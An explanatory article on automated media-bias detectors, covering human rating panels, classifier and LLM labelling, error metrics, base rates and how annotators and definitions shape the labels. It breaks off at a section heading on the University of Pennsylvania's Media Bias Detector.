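# Automated media-bias detectors in journalism, content moderation and policy: benefits, errors and the role of human annotators

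## What media-bias detectors measure and how their errors are counted

Media-bias detectors are programs that label or score news text for slant. Some look for loaded words, some for a one-sided choice of facts, and some for a tilt toward one political side. Researchers use them to compare more articles than people could read, and companies sell the scores to advertisers deciding where to place ads. Scholars have studied media bias since at least the 1950s but have not agreed on a definition. In *The Media Bias Taxonomy*, Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) reviewed computer-science research from 2019 to 2022 and selected 96 papers that used computational methods to detect media bias. They found that researchers often used different names for similar ideas, and that most studied one kind of bias and ignored related kinds.

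### Kinds of bias

An invented news item shows how the kinds of bias differ. The plain version reads: "The Millbrook council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to raise bus fares by 25%. The transit agency says the rise will close a gap in its budget. A riders' group says poorer passengers will pay most of it."

| Kind | How the item changes |
|---|---|
| Lexical bias | "The council rammed through a punishing fare hike on Tuesday." |
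| Framing bias | The report opens with a cleaner who takes four buses a day and reaches the budget gap in its last line. Every word is neutral and every fact is there. |
| Selection bias | The report leaves out the budget gap. Or the paper ignores the vote altogether, though it covered every fare rise under the previous mayor. |
| Political lean | A signed column argues that taxes should pay for buses, and sets out the agency's case fairly. |
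| Inaccuracy | "The council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to double bus fares." |

A reader can spot lexical bias from a single sentence but needs the whole article to spot framing bias. Spotting selection bias requires material from outside the article, such as other outlets' reports or the newspaper's own archive. Spinde and colleagues use "framing bias" more narrowly, for one-sided words and intensifiers, which makes it a form of lexical bias.

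The table includes lean and inaccuracy because people often mistake them for bias. The column leans openly but treats the other side fairly, and the false report about doubled fares uses neutral language. Conversely, AllSides, a company that rates news outlets, notes that "A publication can be accurate yet still biased."

Much of the slant in a news article can come from true facts. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) calls this informational bias, meaning factual content that can sway a reader's opinion. In the Millbrook report, an example might be a line noting that the council's chair drives to work in a car the city pays for, which is true but has little to do with the vote. In the paper's dataset, BASIL, annotators marked 1,727 biased passages across 300 news articles, and informational bias was more common than loaded wording. If that holds beyond these articles, a detector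 built to find loaded words misses the more common kind of bias.

### Human ratings of whole outlets

The best-known bias ratings come from panels of people. Researchers often use these ratings as training labels for automated detectors, and they are also an example of a careful human process.

AllSides, founded in 2012, publishes more than 2,400 ratings on a five-step scale from Left to Right. The ratings are based on scores from −6 to +6, with Center covering −0.99 to +0.99. Its main method is an editorial review by six to nine people, with equal numbers who identify as left, center and right. They read an outlet's homepage, headlines, articles and photos, going back as far as six months. Each reviewer forms a view privately, then discusses it with the panel, where members may persuade one another, before giving a score. AllSides averages the scores within each political group and then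 averages the three results, so that each group has equal weight. The panel can override the result only if everyone present agrees on a new score. AllSides uses no formal scoring rubric because the company believes that fixed weights introduce their own bias.

In a second method, the blind survey, ordinary Americans rate articles without seeing the outlet's name or branding. Visitors to the site can also vote on a rating. These votes do not determine the rating, but AllSides treats heavy disagreement as a reason to review it. The final figure is generally an average of the panel and survey results, and older results count for less. AllSides gives a review full weight for seven months, 55% at 15 months and 10% at two years.

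An outlet's score can fall very close to the boundary between two ratings. In the December 2024 survey by AllSides, the *Washington Post* scored −1.01, which made it Lean Left by two hundredths of a point. On average, left-leaning respondents placed it in the Center, while centrist and right-leaning respondents placed it at Lean Left. Ratings can also change sharply between reviews. In a quicker variant that AllSides (2026) first used in December 2025, six reviewers independently assess 15 headlines and seven full articles. The first outlet reviewed this way, *The Bulwark*, moved from Lean Right to Left. The outlet may have changed, or the method may have caught something that older reviews missed, and it is impossible to tell which from the rating alone.

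Ad Fontes Media, which publishes a well-known chart of news sources, follows more explicit rules. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how three analysts, one each from the left, center and right, score every article for bias, from −42 to +42, and for reliability, from 0 to 64. They consider set factors, including the article's language, the political position it advocates and what it omits. If the three scores fall within eight points of one another, the company averages them. Otherwise, the analysts discuss the article, and a second panel takes over if they cannot agree. Extreme and unreliable articles count for more in an outlet's overall score, so an outlet with an extreme opinion section will score further from the middle than its typical news story does.

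NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-fail tests of credibility and transparency, worth 100 points in all. Avoiding false or egregiously misleading content earns 22 points, and naming article writers earns 5. Political lean is not among the tests. A site can lose 12.5 points if it pushes a viewpoint through one-sided story selection without telling readers, but an openly partisan site can keep those points. Critics have accused NewsGuard of bias against conservative outlets, but Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025) reported no evidence of it.

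### Classifiers and language models

Early software also relied heavily on people. SpinSpotter, a Seattle start-up, launched a browser toolbar in September 2008 that marked "spin" in online news. Users highlighted a passage and chose a fault from a list of seven, which included biased sources, lack of balance and the passive voice. Early reviewers found that the program's own list of suspect phrases was short and that it could not account for context or tone. The site drew 30,000 visitors in its first month and 7,000 in March 2009, when its founders closed it.

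Developers build today's classifiers from a language model already trained on a large body of English text. They train it further on sentences that annotators have marked as biased or not biased. The model produces a probability of bias for each sentence, and training adjusts its internal numbers until those probabilities are close to the annotators' labels. A common training set is BABE, which contains 3,700 sentences from 14 US outlets, labeled by trained annotators.

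In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) compared several such models. The best, a version of the language model RoBERTa, scored 0.85 out of 1 on BABE. They also tested four models that had not been trained on bias labels, and three did about as well as guessing. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that these models had been trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. "Punishing fare hike" and "fare rise" describe the same event, so a model trained this way has little basis for telling which wording is biased.

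When Fahs and colleagues ran the trained RoBERTa on the BASIL articles, its score dropped to 0.70. The drop has several possible causes, because BASIL covers different events and also counts informational bias, whereas BABE concentrates on word choice. It does show that a good score under one definition of bias does not carry over to another. A program that reads one sentence at a time also cannot detect that the Millbrook report never mentions the budget gap.

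A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, needs no special training set. The user supplies an article and an instruction, such as to place the article on a left-right scale and give reasons. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches with human labels on a set of news articles. RoBERTa came closest among the older models, but GPT models agreed with the human labels best overall. If the instruction does not define bias, the answer depends on whatever undocumented notion of bias the model learned in training.

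An LLM can also compare texts, which makes it possible to detect selection bias. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral*, gave a model one fact from a news source along with the matching paragraphs from two sources of different political leanings. They asked the model to estimate what share of five human annotators would call the fact biased. They also used a sentence classifier for a second estimate of bias, but gave it limited weight because it responds only to wording.

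Human and automated approaches now overlap. Ad Fontes Media trained a model on more than 70,000 pieces rated by its analysts, and the model scores about 150,000 articles a day. According to the company's *Methodology*, the public chart still uses human ratings, while business customers can buy scores that combine human and AI ratings.

### Counting errors

To count errors, researchers compare a detector's output with a reference judgment, usually the majority view of several annotators. A false positive is a text flagged as biased that is acceptable under the reference judgment, and a false negative is a biased text that the detector fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased, and recall is the share of biased texts that are flagged. Developers can usually raise one by accepting a lower value for the other. Lai and colleagues count a fact as biased once its combined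 score reaches 0.30; a higher threshold would produce fewer false positives and more false negatives.

The F1 score combines precision and recall into a single number that is closer to the lower of the two. The RoBERTa results use macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for biased texts and the F1 score for acceptable ones.

Agreement between annotators needs different arithmetic, because raw percentages flatter people when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 10% of sentences at random. They will still agree on 82% of them: both pass 81%, and both flag 1%. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

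kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who flag at that rate and agree on 90% of sentences get (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is read in much the same way and can handle larger groups and missing labels. For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which shows whether two raters' scores rise and fall together but not whether they differ by a constant amount. If one rater places every article two points further left than another does, their scores still correlate perfectly.

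Annotators tend to agree only modestly about media bias. BABE's annotators reached an alpha of 0.40. Lai and colleagues' five annotators reached 0.46 on a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half, which means that pairs of them agreed about 73% of the time on average.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Media-bias detectors have no agreed standard to measure against, as spelling checkers do in a dictionary. No version of the Millbrook report, for example, is accepted by everybody as unbiased. AllSides states that there is no "accurate" measure of media bias, and Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating site, concedes in its *Methodology* that no universally accepted formula exists. In *Bias Busters* (2025), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article about such companies, the journalism professor Joan Donovan likened some of them to "a referee in a game that has very few rules."

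Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Suppose all five annotators think a fare rise was cruel. They may well read "punishing" as plain description and label the loaded sentence unbiased. A classifier that learns from their labels will do the same, and its precision and recall will look excellent because both are calculated against those labels. This is a realistic concern, since Spinde and colleagues describe the hostile media phenomenon, in which members of opposing groups each rate the same article as biased against their own side.

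Ad Fontes's published accuracy figure has the same limit. Otero and colleagues report that the model's scores differ from the analysts' by about four points on average, which they consider quite accurate because the analysts' own scores vary by about three. This is good evidence that the model closely reproduces the analysts' scores, but it is not evidence that the analysts are right. An average of four points could also hide larger errors on one kind of outlet.

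Agreement between annotators is still worth measuring. When trained people with the same instructions cannot agree, the instructions probably do not define a stable category, and a classifier can learn little from the resulting labels. Agreement across a politically mixed panel is stronger evidence than agreement among people with the same politics, because shared partisanship cannot explain it, though the panel may still share blind spots. Lai and colleagues treat their labels as a reference signal rather than uncontested truth, which seems about right.

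The detector in *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020) used the political center in place of the missing reference text. It merged left and right articles into one "bias" class and treated center articles as neutral. These labels measure distance from the center, which is political lean. Otero and colleagues point out that content can fall in the middle of their chart because it argues for a centrist position, balances far-left against far-right arguments, sticks to facts, or has nothing to do with politics.

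### How the base rate changes precision

Even if the reference judgments were perfect, a detector's usefulness would depend on the base rate, which is the share of texts that are biased. For example, a detector that correctly classifies 80% of biased articles and 80% of acceptable ones could be run on two batches of 1,000 articles.

| | 100 of 1,000 are biased | 500 of 1,000 are biased |
|---|---|---|
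| Biased articles flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Acceptable articles flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 260 | 500 |
| Precision | 31% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the first batch contains 900 acceptable articles, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them. As a result, more than two in three of its flags in that batch are false alarms. To reach 80% precision there without catching fewer biased articles, it could wrongly flag only 20 of the 900, or about 2%. On 150,000 articles a day, the volume that the Ad Fontes model handles, a detector with these invented error rates and a 10% base rate would wrongly flag 27,000.

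Researchers often test on data that resemble the second column. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, cut BABE down to 1,381 biased and 1,381 unbiased sentences. This balance prevents a model from scoring well by giving every sentence the more common label. But precision on a balanced set is weak evidence of precision on a day's news. In the dataset that Lai and colleagues built from 5,721 articles, about 5,200 of 71,400 facts (7%) were labelled biased. That share is based on single facts rather than whole articles, so it gives only a rough idea of what a newsroom would face.

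The base rate also affects macro-F1. The invented detector scores 0.80 on the balanced batch and 0.66 on the other. The base rate may therefore account for part of RoBERTa's drop from BABE to BASIL, since BASIL's annotators marked fewer than six passages per article and presumably left most sentences unmarked.

The same difficulty arises in medical imaging, where a disease may be more or less common in the training images than among real patients. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) derives corrections for training and prediction. These corrections require some idea of the true rate, which hospitals can often estimate. For news, the rate of bias depends on who is judging. The practical course is to have people label a random sample of the articles the detector will process and measure precision on that sample.

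### Who bears each error

A false positive usually harms the writer first, because a reporter whose sound story is flagged has to defend it or soften it. Where biased articles are rare, most flags will be false positives. A false negative mainly harms readers, who may take the absence of a flag to mean they are getting the full picture. False positives also harm readers who learn to discount good reporting.

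When a detector's errors affect decisions about money and reputation, publishers bear the harm. An advertiser that buys article scores may pull its spending from a page the model has misjudged. NewsGuard's staff contact a publisher before releasing a failing mark so that the publisher can object. This is hardly possible with a system that scores 150,000 articles a day in near real time.

When a regulator relies on a detector, most of the harm from the detector's errors falls on other people. A false positive can lead the regulator to issue an official finding against fair journalism, and a false negative can lead it to dismiss a justified complaint. Chen and colleagues warn that policymakers may misapply a flag that comes without interpretable reasons. An outlet appealing such a flag would also have no specific reasons to contest.

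## How human annotators and definitions shape the labels

A classifier learns what counts as bias from labeled examples. Before training, researchers write a definition of bias, pick the sentences, recruit annotators and decide how to combine several people's answers into one label. Each of these choices can change what the classifier flags. Much of the evidence comes from Timo Spinde, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, and his collaborators, who have collected labels from crowdworkers, trained students, ordinary readers and language models.

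### Crowdworkers and trained students

In *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) set out to record how the general public perceives bias. They collected 1,700 sentences by hand from about 1,000 articles on 14 topics, ten of them contentious, such as abortion and gun control. The articles came from eight US outlets, with three on the left, three on the right and two in the center. The team looked for sentences with loaded wording and used the center outlets, *USA Today* and Reuters, mainly as a source of neutral ones. A classifier trained on this collection could therefore score well partly by recognizing Reuters's writing style.

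The annotators were 784 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each read 20 sentences without seeing the outlet or the surrounding text. They highlighted any words that introduced bias, marked the whole sentence as biased or impartial, and then called it factual, opinionated or mixed. The researchers paid a small bonus for each highlighted word that at least one other annotator had also chosen, and deducted a little for words nobody else chose. This discouraged careless highlighting, but it also gave people a reason to guess what others would pick. Ten people labeled each sentence, and the majority label was used. Agreement between annotators was low, with a kappa of 0.21, and 149 sentences had no majority.

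In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to a different group of annotators to build the BABE dataset. Their "experts" were master's students with backgrounds in data science, computer science, psychology or intercultural communication, and at least six months' experience of media-bias work. For the first three weeks, each student met the team weekly to discuss labels. The students handed in their labels before the meetings so that they could not influence one another. They had to give reasons for their decisions, and the team discarded one annotator's work on that basis. The team paid €15 an hour, in which a student labelled about 40 sentences, and the labels cost roughly €10,000 in total.

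Eight students labeled the same 1,700 sentences as the crowdworkers, which allows a direct comparison.

| On the same 1,700 sentences | Crowdworkers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Labeled biased | 60% | 44% |
| Labeled not biased | 31% | 47% |
| No majority | 9% | 9% |
| Words marked as biased | 3,283 | 1,530 |

An alpha of 0.39 is modest, but agreement in several earlier datasets was close to zero. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021), Spinde attributes the low agreement to crowdworkers struggling with the concept of media bias even when they have detailed instructions.

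The comparison is good evidence that training makes people more consistent, but weaker evidence that it makes them more correct, because the students learned to apply guidelines that the researchers wrote and refined with them. When only the crowd flagged a sentence, the crowd may have overreacted, or the students may have learned not to flag it. *NewsUnfold* (Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues, 2024) compared BABE-based labels with those of four other experts and concluded that BABE often labels subtly biased sentences as unbiased.

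A short course may be enough to make annotators more consistent. *News Ninja* (2024) tested a game in which paid players complete a tutorial on media bias and then label sentences, 370 from the BABE dataset and 150 new ones. Spinde's group reports on its website, Media Bias Research, that crowdworkers trained this way can agree with each other significantly more than the annotators of expert datasets do.

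### How large BABE is

Spinde and colleagues report that BABE contains 3,700 sentences, the 1,700 from MBIC and 2,000 new ones. *Introducing MBIB* (2023), a collection of bias datasets for testing detectors, lists 3,673. *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (2024) also counts 3,673, of which 1,810 are biased and 1,863 unbiased, and says annotators could not agree on the missing 27. That explanation is doubtful, because five annotators choosing between two labels cannot tie.

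The figure of 3,700 sentences is probably rounded. The BABE paper reports that 49.26% of its sentences are biased, and no whole number of sentences out of 3,700 gives that percentage. A count of 1,810 out of 3,674 does if the extra decimals are cut off rather than rounded, as they seem to be in the paper's other percentages. The best estimate for the size of the original dataset is therefore about 3,670 sentences.

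The file that developers download from Hugging Face's *BABE* page is larger, with 4,121 sentences (3,121 for training and 1,000 for testing). The surplus may come from 1,000 unlabeled sentences that the team had set aside for future work, but the download page includes no explanation. So two papers can report scores "on BABE" from tests on different sentences. Fahs and colleagues list published scores from about 0.80 to 0.93 and warn that differences in test procedure make such comparisons rough.

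### From labels to a classifier

Spinde and colleagues trained the language model BERT on BABE's majority labels, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.789. An older method that relied on word lists and grammatical features reached 0.569.

They then added a preliminary round of training on about 129,000 headlines that nobody had read for bias. They labeled headlines from partisan outlets as biased and headlines from outlets with high journalistic standards as neutral. The score rose to 0.804, a gain about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. The team had already used AllSides's outlet ratings to choose the sources of its sentences, so the extra round brought outlet ratings into the classifier a second time. Training on more headlines will not correct any errors in those ratings.

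### Labels from readers

NewsUnfold is a news-reading site that replaces paid annotators with its own readers. A classifier trained on BABE colors each sentence yellow for biased or gray for not biased, and readers click to agree or disagree. Hinterreiter and colleagues first tested this on paid participants and analyzed the answers of 206. One group saw the classifier's verdict on every sentence, another on every second sentence, and a third saw no verdicts. Seeing the verdict first made little measurable difference. In all three groups, agreement between annotators (alpha) was between 0.20 and 0.23, and F1 scores against expert labels were about 0.57.

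The team then opened the site to volunteers for eight days in March 2023. Of the 158 people who read articles, 33 gave feedback. Sentences needed at least five votes to enter the dataset, and 310 of the 357 were included. The volunteers agreed with each other more than BABE's annotators did, with an alpha of 0.504 compared with 0.399. Experts who checked the 310 labels agreed with 91% of them. In 25 of the 28 disputed cases, the experts considered the sentence biased and the readers did not. Direct quotations were the main problem, as readers seemed unsure whether a biased quotation makes the reporting biased. Adding these sentences to BABE's raised a classifier's F1 score from 0.804 to 0.824, an increase the researchers concede may not be substantial.

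The buttons cannot explain the higher agreement, because paid participants had used the same ones and agreed less than half as well. The volunteers came through LinkedIn, Instagram and university notice boards, and may have resembled one another. The team did not ask about their backgrounds, to avoid disturbing their reading. The volunteers also chose which sentences to rate and may have skipped the hard ones. The researchers acknowledge that a political group could vote in bulk on an open site to tilt the classifier. Their spam filter removed 47 of 1,997 votes.

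### Labels from language models

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, used LLMs to label sentences for bias. They gathered about 400,000 sentences from articles by outlets whose political category AllSides and Ad Fontes agree on. An earlier estimate was that only about 10% of sentences in news articles are biased, so the team used an existing classifier to pick a sample in which roughly half were expected to be biased. Three small open models (Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B) then labeled each sentence, and the team used the majority label. Each prompt contained eight human-labeled examples from BABE, with explanations by GPT-4. After the team removed some sentences to balance the political groups, the dataset, called Anno-lexical, had 48,330 sentences.

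The team trained RoBERTa on these labels and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The measure uses all four possible outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. The hypothetical detector from the base-rate example, which is right 80% of the time, scores 0.60 when half the articles are biased and 0.41 when 10% are.

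| On 1,000 BABE test sentences | MCC |
|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.569 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.588 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.614 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.639 |
| RoBERTa trained on LLM labels | 0.662 |
| RoBERTa trained on BABE's human labels | 0.678 |

The new classifier scored 0.05 to 0.09 higher than the LLMs that labeled its training data, a gain reported as 5 to 9%. Most of that gain came from combining the three LLMs, whose mistakes partly cancel out, and training added another 0.023. The classifier is also about a hundredth the size of Llama 2 13B, so it is far cheaper to run.

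The human-trained version scored slightly higher, but it had an advantage because the test came from the same dataset as its training sentences. On BASIL, with only loaded wording counted as bias, the LLM-trained version scored 0.205 and the human-trained version 0.174. Both scores are poor. About five in six of each classifier's flags were wrong, partly because both often flagged informational bias, which did not count.

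Each LLM label appears to be less useful than a human one. When the researchers cut the LLM-labeled training set from 34,000 sentences to 3,000, about the size of BABE's, the score on BABE fell to 0.638. They also stress-tested each classifier by altering sentences and checking whether it responded as it should.

| Stress test | Passed, trained on human labels | Passed, trained on LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
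| Short neutral statements should pass as unbiased | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| Swapping place names should not change the verdict | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Swapping a name for a pronoun should not change it | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Swapping one minority group for another should not change it | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Adding loaded words to a neutral sentence should change it | 41.3% | 66.4% |

The LLM-trained classifier changed its label in about 15% of cases when only the name of the group changed, which is a serious fault in a tool that might be used to assess coverage of minorities. The human-trained classifier did somewhat better on that test, but it missed more than half of the sentences in which researchers had inserted words such as "shockingly." BABE's annotators were trained to find this kind of loaded wording, and the classifier's respectable overall score hides its failure to detect it.

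The three LLM annotators are now several generations old, and stronger models would probably label better. GPT-4 Turbo, which the team left out because of its cost, outscored all three in a preliminary test. The team still relied on human labels from BABE for the examples in the prompts, the ranking used to choose the models and one of the two final tests.

| | MBIC | BABE | NewsUnfold | Anno-lexical |
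|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 784 crowdworkers | 8 trained students | 33 volunteer readers | 3 LLMs |
| Labeled sentences | 1,700 | About 3,700 | 310 | 48,330 |
| Votes per sentence | 10 | 5 or 8 | At least 5 | 3 |
| What they saw | One sentence at a time | One sentence at a time, after weeks of training | Whole articles with a classifier's verdicts | One sentence and eight labeled examples |

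### Changing the question

The four datasets above all concern loaded wording, while *BiasLab* (Solaiman, 2025) measures political lean. Two crowdworkers rated each of 300 articles from partisan outlets on how positive or negative it was toward the Democratic Party and, separately, toward the Republican Party. They also chose reasons from a list that included emotional language and one-sided sourcing. Workers first had to pass a seven-question test, which Solaiman refined after a pilot in which some workers took any criticism of Donald Trump as a sign of left-wing bias.

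| Workers' combined verdict | Articles |
|---|---|
| Matched the outlet's known lean | 144 |
| Center | 72 |
| Opposite to the outlet's lean | 54 |
| One worker said left, the other right | 30 |

When one worker chose "center" and the other chose a side, Solaiman used the side, reasoning that "center" often signaled uncertainty. That guess is reasonable, but the rule turns disagreement into a firm label, and another rule would have produced a different dataset.

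Solaiman also gave the task to GPT-4o, whose labels matched the outlet's lean for 59% of articles, compared with 48% for the workers. This gap does not show that GPT-4o judged the articles better, because the workers chose "center" more often, and "center" could never match in a sample with no centrist outlets. When the workers labeled an article left or right, as they did for 198 articles, their label matched the outlet's lean 73% of the time.

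### The definitions experiment

Datasets built by different teams vary in their sentences, annotators and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the definition. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that could isolate it. They wrote definitions, all drawn from existing research, for three concepts in each of four categories of bias.

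| Category | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Loaded word choice | Grammar that hides or stresses who acted | Demeaning labels for people |
| Gender | Who appears as an expert and who does not | Stereotyped traits | Irrelevant attention to looks or family |
| Political | Openly favorable or hostile judgments | Which issues get covered | The same facts cast as success or failure |
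| Context | Missing facts | Unequal treatment of sources | Needless emotional detail |

The choice of definition can change which sentences about the Millbrook fare rise count as biased. "The council rammed through a punishing fare hike" is biased under the first linguistic definition. "Bus fares were raised by 25%" is biased under the second, because it hides who raised them. Neither is biased under the third, which would require something like calling the passengers "freeloaders."

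Each concept had a short definition with one example and a long one with three, making 24 definitions. The 354 participants, all US residents recruited through the research platform Prolific, each received one randomly chosen definition per category, so they could not adjust their answers by comparing definitions. Each participant read six of 300 news articles and rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that the article contained each category of bias. This produced 8,496 ratings. Four LLMs rated every article under every definition, which produced another 28,800.

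For linguistic bias, the average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average article counted as biased under the first definition and unbiased under the other two. For gender bias, ratings averaged 2.33 under the first definition and about 2.02 under the others. In the political and context categories, average ratings differed by at most about 0.2 between definitions.

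Longer definitions changed only the linguistic ratings, which rose from 3.24 with short definitions to 3.50 with long ones. Adding more examples of the same concept may therefore do little to help confused annotators.

The choice of concept explained only about 4% of the variation in linguistic ratings and about 1% or less in the other categories. Two people who rated the same article under the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average, more than the 0.80-point gap between the highest and lowest average linguistic ratings. The researchers also wrote the definitions to be as different as they could justify, so two typical datasets might differ less. Demeaning labels may also be rarer in news than loaded words, in which case participants correctly reported fewer of them. That reading supports the paper's main point that datasets of "linguistic bias" can measure different things under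 one name.

The choice of concept matters more for LLMs than for people.

| Largest difference between concepts, in points | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

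(The human figures here are slightly higher than the averages above imply; the paper gives both.) The one exception is Llama on gender, where it gave almost every article the lowest score. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general sense of "bias" to the task, which weakens the effect of the instruction, while LLMs apply the wording literally. This is useful for measuring one narrow concept, but a user who wants the everyday meaning of bias may not notice that a small change of concept in the prompt can change the result, because the LLMs' stated confidence stayed nearly constant while their ratings changed.

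The LLMs also gave lower ratings on average (2.09 to 2.45) than people did (3.11). GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, while LLM ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.26 to 0.51. Noise in the human ratings accounts for some of that gap. Even so, a team that checks one LLM's labels against another's could conclude that the labels are reliable when both LLMs differ from human judgment in the same way.

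To measure agreement under a single definition, the researchers had two to four people rate the same article in 15% of cases.

| Category | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Political | 0.56 |
| Context | 0.18 |
| Linguistic | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.11 |

The uncertainty range for gender includes zero. Political bias had the highest agreement and the smallest shift between definitions, which suggests that Americans share a fairly stable idea of it. Agreement on linguistic bias was 0.17, well below BABE's 0.40, but the participants here were untrained and rated whole articles on a six-point scale. Participants who felt confident gave more extreme ratings, and the researchers warn against treating confidence as a sign of reliability.

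Wessel and colleagues released all 37,296 ratings as MUDD, the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset. They recommend that anyone using LLM labels try at least two concepts and report how much the results change. They do not endorse using MUDD to train classifiers that would publicly label outlets or journalists as biased.

### Whether annotators' politics distort the labels

Wessel and colleagues found little sign that annotators' politics affect their labels, although the hostile media phenomenon gives reason to expect it. After accounting for definitions, they found that the effects of political orientation and gender attitudes on ratings were within 0.10 points of zero, a margin they had set in advance. But participants placed their politics on a scale from 0 to 7, so if the margin applies to each step, as it would for an ordinary regression estimate, people at opposite ends could still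 differ by up to 0.7 points.

Other studies have found clearer effects. In MBIC, annotators with similar politics, especially liberals, agreed more with one another. In two experiments summarized by Media Bias Research, conservative participants were generally less accurate at spotting biased sentences. Wessel and colleagues themselves cite earlier research, some of it on toxic language and hate speech, in which annotators' politics and demographics predicted their ratings.

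These findings can be reconciled, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose a left-leaning annotator gives left-leaning articles a 2 and right-leaning articles a 4, and a right-leaning annotator does the reverse. Both average 3, so politics appears to have no effect, yet they differ by two points on every article. Wessel and colleagues drew their articles from left, center and right outlets, so these effects would largely cancel out in their averages. The MBIC team measured agreement among like-minded annotators, which is not affected by this cancellation.

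The instructions may also matter. A participant looking for one specific thing, such as grammar that hides who acted, has less room for political instinct than someone judging whether a post is offensive. Conservatives' lower accuracy depends on who wrote the answer key. According to *Voices in a Crowd* (2024), 44.3% of MBIC's annotators leaned left and 26.7% leaned right. A key written by a group like that could make conservatives look less accurate even if both sides were equally partisan.

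On this evidence, people's politics probably affects which articles they flag more than how many. A direct test would compare how left- and right-leaning annotators label the same left- and right-leaning articles.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Majority voting treats disagreement as noise, which works well if annotators make independent mistakes. When each of five people is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. A team that takes this view should train its annotators, add more of them and keep only the winning label.

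Voting can also hide disagreement. BABE's eight students did not reach a majority on 9% of the MBIC sentences. With five students, ties were impossible, so even disputed sentences received labels. In training, a label chosen by three of the five students counts as much as one chosen by all five.

On the opposing view, some disagreement reflects real ambiguity or a real difference in perspective, and averaging the labels loses that information. *Voices in a Crowd* uses MBIC to search for groups of annotators who share a point of view. The political mix it reports for MBIC's annotators can be used to show how a pool's makeup may determine a label. Suppose 80% of left-leaning annotators, 50% of those in the center and 20% of those on the right would call a sentence biased. In a pool with MBIC's political mix, about 55% would flag it, making the majority label "biased." If the pool's left and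 right shares were swapped, about 45% would flag it, and the label would be "not biased." Recruiting more people from the same pool would make the result look more certain without reducing the effect of its political mix.

Researchers can keep this information by training on the share of annotators who flagged a sentence, as Hinterreiter and colleagues suggest for later versions of NewsUnfold. A classifier would then estimate, for example, that 60% of readers would flag a sentence. This is more informative than a yes or no, but an editor or moderator still has to decide what share justifies action. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of people who supplied the labels, so researchers would need to record who those people were, which the MBIC team did but the NewsUnfold team chose not to do.

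Asking annotators to rate the same item twice would help separate careless answers, which tend to change, from settled views. Participants in the definitions experiment rated each article only once, and Wessel and colleagues propose adding hidden repeats. Publishing vote counts would also help. The BABE file on Hugging Face has one bias label per sentence and no vote counts, so a developer who trains a model on that file alone cannot tell a three-to-two decision from a unanimous one. The team released the eight students' individual ratings separately.

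## The University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector

People and language models both change their answers when the definition of bias changes, so one option is to stop asking them whether an article is biased. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Computational Social Science Lab do this with the Media Bias Detector, a free website that opened in June 2024. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to label articles on large news publishers' homepages. The site shows the topics, tone and political lean of each publisher's coverage and leaves users to judge whether the pattern amounts to bias. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *The Media Bias Detector*, test its labels against people's, and release data on more than 140,000 articles from 2024.

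### Why it gives no bias score

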